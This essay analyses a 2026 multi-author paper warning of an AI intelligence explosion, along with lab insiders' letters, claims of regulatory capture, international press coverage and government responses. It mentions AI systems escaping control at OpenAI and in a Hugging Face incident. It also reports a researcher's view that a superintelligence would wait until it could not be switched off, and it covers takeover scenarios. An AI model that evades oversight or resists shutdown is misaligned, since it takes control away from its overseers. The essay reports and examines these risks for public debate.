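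None of the companies appears to have endorsed or rejected the September paper, though Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the July letter, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The letter asked for much less than the paper, so endorsing it doesn't show that they support auditors or speed limits. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included both in his November plan, which puts him close to the paper on those points.

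### Pachocki's warning and OpenAI's target

In early September, three weeks before the paper, Pachocki published the essay *An Alien Mind*. As 杨 reports in *AI面临失控？*, Pachocki wrote that AI would soon be able to improve itself without human help, and worried that nobody was prepared for the consequences. Pachocki called for stricter work on alignment and slower development where necessary, and hoped that labs would slow down voluntarily until they had common safety standards.

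Pachocki also leads research at a company that aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The conflict is visible in the paper's references, where Chan and colleagues cite two works as evidence that frontier labs are trying to automate AI research: Pachocki's essay and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote.

Lab insiders usually explain this as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs would both rather slow down together than race. If one lab slows alone, it loses its lead and the dangerous system gets built anyway. If its rival slows, the lab can win by carrying on. Each lab therefore races whatever the other does, although both would accept a rule that bound them equally. Anthropic likewise wrote in its report, which the Council on Foreign Relations quotes, that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded labs in several countries to agree.

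So it is consistent to work on automated research while asking for a law that limits it. But this argument excuses too much. Any lab can use it as long as one rival carries on, and a lab that had no intention of slowing down would make the same argument.

Some critics reject the excuse altogether and don't think an Anthropic co-founder's warning makes up for the company's work. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can build itself.

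### Clark's lecture to the IMF

Clark accepts some of the responsibility. On 17 October he gave the Per Jacobsson lecture to economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. Introducing the text in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he calls himself a narrator of what is happening in AI, one of the main agents behind it and a translator between communities, and says he is trying to be clear about "my own culpability".

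Clark's argument starts from a problem economists know well. For half a century, countries have employed more and more researchers while each one has produced less. He thinks AI could reverse this decline by doing part of the research. This began with software, and he expects science and robotics to follow. His examples include AI contributions to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, viruses that researchers designed from scratch with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely.

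Most of these uses rely on the same underlying models, so a general advance affects many fields at once, and some of the effects are harmful. Better coding, for instance, also made AI better at cyberattacks.

Clark was far more confident in the lecture than in the paper he had co-written less than three weeks before. Chan and colleagues write only that an intelligence explosion "could" happen. Clark told the IMF that "the singularity is here", meaning a period in which AI advances science and technology so quickly that people struggle to keep up.

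The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, because Clark's singularity covers all of science and has no minimum speed. But a central banker who heard the lecture would probably be much more certain afterwards than one who read the paper. A paper with 22 authors tends towards what all of them can accept, so it is a better guide to the group's beliefs than the lecture, which better reflects Clark's own.

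Clark's openness about his role is welcome, but he should have treated one of his figures more carefully. He says Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years, and offers this as concrete evidence that one person can build what used to take a team. Anthropic had warned that a similar eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Clark also chose to speak mainly about benefits and left a fuller account of the risks for later newsletters.

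### Earlier collective warnings

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs to pause giant AI experiments. Two months later, according to Brookings, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. It called for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

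The sentence was short enough for people who disagreed about almost everything else to sign. It contained no mechanism, deadline or policy, so a chief executive could sign it without having to change anything at work.

In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that they were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable while governments had no effective oversight. The Hill quotes their objection that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

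The July 2026 letter came from a much larger group and had support from senior leaders. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) accurately describes the letter as a request for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary.

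| Date | Who signed | Whom they addressed | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Supporters of the Future of Life Institute's letter | AI labs | A pause in giant AI experiments |
| May 2023 | Hundreds of scientists, executives and others | No one in particular | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction |
| 2024 | 13 current and former lab employees, six of them anonymous | AI companies | Freedom to criticise employers over risks |
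| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | The US government | An international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research |
| September 2026 | 22 authors, at least four of them with company posts | Governments | Reporting, auditors, ways to slow or halt research, emergency plans |

The July signatories included Pachocki, Clark, Amodei, Kaplan, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's Anca Dragan. A first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later passed 1,300, according to Willison.

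About three quarters of the first-day signatories came from the two companies that endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI itself had helped shape the letter's wording. Even so, 267 people signed anonymously. Some may just have wanted privacy, but others may still have expected repercussions from signing publicly.

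Hinton and Bengio did not belong on a letter for company employees. Like the 2023 statement, the September paper names them alongside lab leaders, but it also lists measures that legislators could turn into law.

### The charge of self-interest

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its companies instead of the public. Sacks was criticizing the plan, not the September paper, but the two share several proposals.

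Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) is more sympathetic. It advises taking Anthropic's September warning seriously without using it as a pretext to entrench US labs or escalate the rivalry with China.

The charge can be true even if the researchers are honest, because someone who sincerely fears an intelligence explosion can still find it easiest to support the remedies that hurt their employer least.

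Compliance has fixed costs, which weigh more on small companies. If reports, auditors and secure facilities cost $50 million a year, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a lab with $500 million would spend 10%. Two large labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, already voluntarily publish many of the figures that Chan and colleagues want every frontier lab to report, so a law requiring those figures could create less new work for them than for their competitors.

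A speed limit could protect the leader directly. Suppose the limit is 10 points a year, the leading lab is at 160 and its rival is at 140. As long as the leader uses its full allowance, the rival can't legally catch up, however good its ideas are. A fixed ceiling of 170 would let the rival draw level, because the leader would soon have to stop. The paper mentions limits on growth, not a fixed ceiling, so its version favours whoever is ahead when the rule begins.

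The labs could also receive public money, because they would be well placed to get the prizes, tax incentives and compute that the paper suggests for safety research.

Critics can also cite Anthropic's position on open models. Willison notes that the company did not sign a letter on open-weights models. In the response Anthropic published three days later, Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, though he also said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weights models. Such a crackdown might keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors.

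A company that warns that its models may soon design their own successors is also advertising to investors that those models are extremely valuable. 杨 reports that the start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised $650 million, and that Inherent, founded by former DeepMind researchers, has raised $50 million for similar work.

There is some evidence against the advertising theory. 中财网's *AI巨头紧急联合预警* (2026) reports that AI-related shares fell after lab leaders called for a slowdown in September. But it mostly covers makers of chips and data centres, which lose sales if AI companies build less, and doesn't show whether the warnings made the labs themselves more or less attractive to investors.

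Another criticism is that Chan and colleagues direct their recommendations to policymakers and ask nothing of the labs directly. Legislation takes years, so a lab author can support strict rules now without any immediate consequences for their employer. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, did address the labs when he signed the July letter, adding that he would like them to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved. Pachocki made a similar request in his essay.

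### Authors without a stake

Seventeen of the 22 authors have no reported post at an AI company. Barto, a retired professor, and Greaves, a philosopher, are unlikely to have signed to protect OpenAI or Anthropic from competition. Hinton left Google and has warned about AI's dangers for years.

Some of these authors are from GovAI, Forethought and similar organisations, which study the risks of advanced AI and gain attention and funding when governments take those risks seriously. That could lead them to overstate the danger, but it gives them no reason to protect large labs from competitors.

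The concern extends well beyond the author list. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Field and colleagues found that nearly all of their interviewees favoured measures to make labs more transparent, even though they disagreed about explosive growth.

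### Demands that would burden the labs

The paper's strictest reporting and auditing rules would fall first on labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas regulatory capture usually puts the burden on outsiders. Independent testing before internal use would be especially burdensome for these labs, because it would delay their use of new models to speed up their own research. In the GovAI summary, Chan and colleagues also want the option to shut down high-stakes experiments. A company trying to avoid oversight would be unlikely to ask for inspectors in its offices.

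This answers the charge fairly well for auditors but much less well for speed limits, which can burden the leader yet preserve its lead. Governments are also asked only to "consider" these measures, so a company can support them in general and later oppose every workable version. How it acts when a legislature debates a particular bill will be better evidence of its position than its employees' signatures.

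### Inside knowledge as evidence

The lab authors have information that people outside the labs don't. Pachocki knows how OpenAI's unreleased models perform, and Clark knows how Anthropic's staff use theirs. They would be among the first to know if the idea of an intelligence explosion looked absurd from inside the labs.

The more likely a person was to sign anyway, the less their signature should count as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a lab's unpublished results are equally likely to be alarming or reassuring. If the lab's chief scientist would sign such a paper nine times in ten with alarming results and one time in ten with reassuring ones, the signature raises the chance that the results are alarming to 90%. If the scientist would sign six times in ten even with reassuring results, perhaps out of long-held conviction or because the warning helps the company, the chance rises only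 to 60%.

The paper offers little basis for choosing between those cases, because the lab authors disclose no new results in it. The company figures all come from documents that the labs or METR had already published. Some of the other evidence comes from the authors' own earlier work. Clark co-wrote the source for the 80% share of code, Clune helped build the automated pipeline whose paper passed peer review, and Davidson and Korinek co-wrote the study on tasks that resist automation. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it means that the authors' agreement with these sources is not independent confirmation. The estimates of *r*, on which the five-week figure depends, come from people outside the author list.

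Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity than a co-author's signature, because Coxon gave up a job at one of the leading labs. But the public still can't see the results behind Coxon's judgement, so the resignation is no better than a signature as evidence about the technology.

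## Press coverage and political response

On 28 September, Olson opened the Axios story with the paper's authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and described its policy proposals near the end. The same day, The Wall Street Journal reported the paper as a call for urgent oversight of self-improving systems. A few hours later, Stan drew on the Journal's report for an article on the European technology site The Next Web, and also opened with the best-known authors.

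The emphasis changed as the story spread. Less than nine hours after Axios published, 정 opened a report for the South Korean site inews24 with the danger that AI could escape human control and, in the worst case, cause human extinction. In Romania, Jucan's (2026) headline, *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, describes the "godfathers of AI" as worried about a dangerous "explosion". The Romanian site added "dangerous"; the paper defines the term only by speed. The summary below the headline mentions the lab executives and the call for governments to prepare.

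Gioino's article in Fortune on 2 October, based on the Washington briefing by two of the authors, led with safety failures that had already happened inside the labs.

### Hinton's post and the Chinese coverage

A second wave of coverage followed in China after Hinton posted on X on 3 October. 董 reported on the financial news site Wallstreetcn that Hinton had called the idea of an intelligence explosion old, but said many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon. His statement was about researchers' opinions and added no new evidence to the paper.

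The post probably helped the paper reach Chinese readers. A Chinese translation, for which Chan and colleagues thank Zilan Qian, would also have made the paper much easier to cover.

In the headlines of two of the Chinese articles, 董 and 梦瑶 (2026, *Hinton发了首篇RSI论文*) call it Hinton's first paper on recursive self-improvement. This is misleading because the paper has 22 authors, with Alan Chan as the lead and Hinton named fifth. The headlines also attach a Nobel laureate's name to a growth calculation whose most important numbers come from Ho and Whitfill.

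The Chinese articles also attribute to the paper some blunter or broader claims from the GovAI summary by Chan and colleagues. 董 credits the paper with the summary's claim that OpenAI's systems often complete research tasks that would take staff days. In the paper, Chan and colleagues say only that the best systems complete tasks that take experts hours to days. DeepTech深科技's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026) likewise says the paper proposes response plans for cyber and biological emergencies, but only the summary names these emergencies in connection with the plans.

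### Five weeks, with and without the conditions

For the five-week figure, Chan and colleagues assume that AI does all the research, the returns to research effort stay at their estimated level, and no other bottleneck appears. Under these conditions, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The table shows how much of this each account reported.

| Account | AI does all the research | Returns stay the same | No other bottleneck | About 1.5 years |
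|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepTech深科技, main text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 董, main text | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 董, summary above the article | Yes | No | No | No |
| 梦瑶, opening list of main points | No | No | No | No |
| Olson | No | No | No | No |

Olson's account is accurate but short and vague. It says that "in one scenario" a year's worth of advances could take "a matter of weeks". The article later says that an explosion is far from certain, but it also reports the authors as saying that AI able to automate its own improvement "will create" an explosion, where the paper says "could".

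梦瑶 and 董 both say that a year of progress could take five weeks "in extreme cases". This suggests that the figure is the most extreme outcome the authors consider possible, when it comes from their central estimates. The phrase makes the calculation look more cautious, but 梦瑶's list and 董's summary also make it look more certain by omitting conditions.

The missing year and a half also matters, because it begins only when AI does all the research. If that happened at the end of 2028, the date by which Clark gives it at least a 60% chance, then on the paper's central estimates a year of progress would first take five weeks in about May 2030. A reader who saw only Wallstreetcn's headline that humanity's window may be short could easily have thought this would happen much sooner.

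Most of the longer accounts described the obstacles but left some out. Olson lists compute, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and long training runs, but not data. Olson also attributes the diminishing returns to "expanding capabilities", but in the paper the term means that extra research effort brings smaller and smaller gains. 董 includes data but leaves out tasks that are hard to automate. This omission is more serious because such tasks could keep a lab from ever reaching the full automation that the five-week calculation assumes.

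DeepTech深科技 had the most careful main text of these outlets. It added a sensible point of its own, that agents can run many experiments at once but may struggle to judge which results matter. But its headline went further than the paper, with the claim that an intelligence explosion is closer than people imagine.

### The workforce of millions

The claim that one lab could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers depends on AI systems reaching expert level and costing about as much to run as today's systems. 董 and DeepTech深科技 report both conditions, while Olson and Stan mention expert level but omit the cost. Much higher running costs could reduce the number from millions to tens of thousands.

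梦瑶 writes that labs could in theory jump from thousands of researchers to millions. "Jump" is fair if both conditions hold, because the estimate is based on chips that a lab already has, and the lab wouldn't need to build a data centre first.

### Extinction in the headlines

The South Korean press emphasized the risk of extinction, which Axios didn't mention. In the paper, extinction is the last step in a chain that includes weaker oversight and loss of control, and it occurs only "at the extreme".

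The headline of Seoul Shinmun's *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (2026) includes the phrase "human extinction if there is an intelligence explosion" (in translation), which omits the steps between the two. The newspaper's summary of the same article instead understates the danger. It doesn't mention extinction, and it treats loss of control as the extreme outcome, whereas the paper treats it as one of three main dangers.

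The Segye Ilbo ran a similar headline, *“AI 지능 폭발 통제 못하면 인류 멸망” vs “AI는 폭주 안한다”* (김, 2026), which translates in part as "humanity perishes if it can't control an AI intelligence explosion". The article's summary of the paper is much more accurate and keeps the words "extreme", "marginalization" and "extinction". Both newspapers put the warning in quotation marks, although the sentence does not appear in the paper. Korean headlines often use quotation marks for a paraphrase, but a reader could reasonably take the words as a direct quotation.

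Stan kept the paper's wording almost intact. The most serious risk DeepTech深科技 described was that people could gradually lose effective control of highly autonomous systems.

A handful of articles can't represent a whole country's press. In this group, headlines often differed more from the text below them than coverage differed between countries. Headlines in Seoul exaggerated the threat of extinction and headlines in China exaggerated speed, but the articles themselves included many of the qualifications.

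### Proposals that got little attention

Reporters mostly covered the most concrete proposals. Olson mentions incident reports, independent evaluators, safety requirements for testing and ways to pause certain work. 정 mentions reports on automation, inspectors stationed inside the companies, ways to reduce or pause development, and emergency plans for job losses and international conflict. 董 gives the longest list, adding isolated research environments, oversight of data centres and international agreements.

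None of these three accounts, nor DeepTech深科技's summary of the proposals, mentions the following:

- a limit on how far capabilities may rise in a given period
- a policy on deterring other countries from scaling up automated research
- war games that simulate an intelligence explosion
- government AI that follows the law
- tools that help citizens detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

The first omission is surprising, because a speed limit became one of the main subjects of debate in November, when Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI published their own versions. The last two are the paper's main protections against a government that uses AI to escape checks on its power. 董 and DeepTech深科技 describe that danger but say little about the paper's proposals for addressing it, while Olson and 정 don't describe it.

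These accounts also leave out the authors' warning that governments could abuse the power to slow research, and so make the paper look like a simpler plea for state control than it is.

### Replies to the argument

김 contrasts the paper with a statement by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI does not run out of control. 김 presents Huang as rejecting the general view that AI is uncontrollable, so there is little basis for calling his statement a reply to the paper. It doesn't address returns to research effort or who will check the work of automated researchers. It is also hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face incident if it means that AI systems never act outside their operators' control. Nvidia makes its money from chips that an international slowdown might restrict, though Huang could sincerely hold the same view without that interest.

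The more useful discussion came from people already working on the problem, such as Tadepalli with the October model. Naam's economic criticism was sharper, but it appeared a day before the paper, so it can't have been a reply.

The authors' follow-ups did little to answer such objections. The Washington briefing was mostly about current failures, and Hinton's post, as 董 reports it, was about what researchers now believe. Neither helps determine whether experiments need ever more compute.

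### The New York hearing

Three former lab researchers testified about the dangers the paper describes at a New York City Council hearing in early October, according to *“AI风险吹哨人”作证* (高智谋, 2026). The article doesn't mention the paper, so their testimony shouldn't be read as a response to Chan and colleagues.

Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, put the chance of people losing control of AI on the current path at more than half, and said that extinction could follow. Coxon also said that AI now writes most of the code and that people no longer check it as carefully, which supports the paper's claim that automation removes opportunities to notice faults. This is only one person's account, but it is more informative than the probability estimate because Coxon had seen the work being done.

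Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at about a third and expected a superintelligent system to wait until people could no longer switch it off. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, worried that even if the companies kept control of their systems, their leaders could become dictators or oligarchs, a concern close to the paper's third danger.

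Policy chiefs and other executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta attended online. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to take part only after the council threatened to subpoena them.

New York City's draft bills would ban companies from marketing, selling or deploying an AI system in the city until outside experts had reviewed it. Every AI tool used there would need an emergency stop switch. A company that broke either rule would face a $25,000 fine, and the fines would fund cash rewards for whistleblowers.

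These rules would hardly affect an intelligence explosion. A lab could automate its research in California for months before it sold anything in New York, and an off switch on a customer's copy wouldn't stop the agents inside the lab. The fine is also tiny, equal to about ten days of the median OpenAI researcher's AI use at list prices. The whistleblower rewards might do more, because they could bring out information about internal research that product reviews wouldn't reveal.

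### Trump's task force

President Trump's position varied during the autumn. On 14 September, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). On 4 October, six days after the paper appeared, he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026) names Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the task force's leader.

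In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

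The paper's main proposals are difficult to fit into that position. Compulsory reports and auditors inside the labs would probably count as robust regulation, while voluntary access and talks with China might not. The task force could still collect the information Chan and colleagues want governments to have, but a new body doesn't by itself give officials the right to see a lab's records.

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

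The British proposal is closer to the paper in substance. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office published the call as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026).

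Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The first three aims overlap with the paper's reporting and auditing proposals, but the four do not include a limit on the pace of research. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

The compact is still a plan for negotiations. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), although a parliamentary committee had called in September for a bill. Britain could require reports from labs operating there without waiting for the G20, and experience with such a law would help negotiators decide what the compact should require. But most frontier labs have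 their headquarters elsewhere, so a British law alone would not cover much of their research.

### Did any official cite the paper?

Neither Trump, Burnham nor any other official is known to have cited the paper, and the dates can't show that it influenced them. Many other warnings had come in the weeks before it appeared. Coxon's resignation post had drawn more than 100 million views, according to a Wallstreetcn headline, and dozens of fellows of the Royal Society had signed a joint letter, according to DeepTech深科技. Amodei had called for a slowdown, and OpenAI had paused training for a second time after another escape. Any of these, or undisclosed briefings, could have influenced a government.

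The Manchester Compact's four aims are too general to be traced to the September 2026 call. Governments and campaigners were discussing human oversight and independent checks on AI long before then. A direct citation would be the simplest evidence of influence, followed by a proposal distinctive enough to trace, such as a rule that labs report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.
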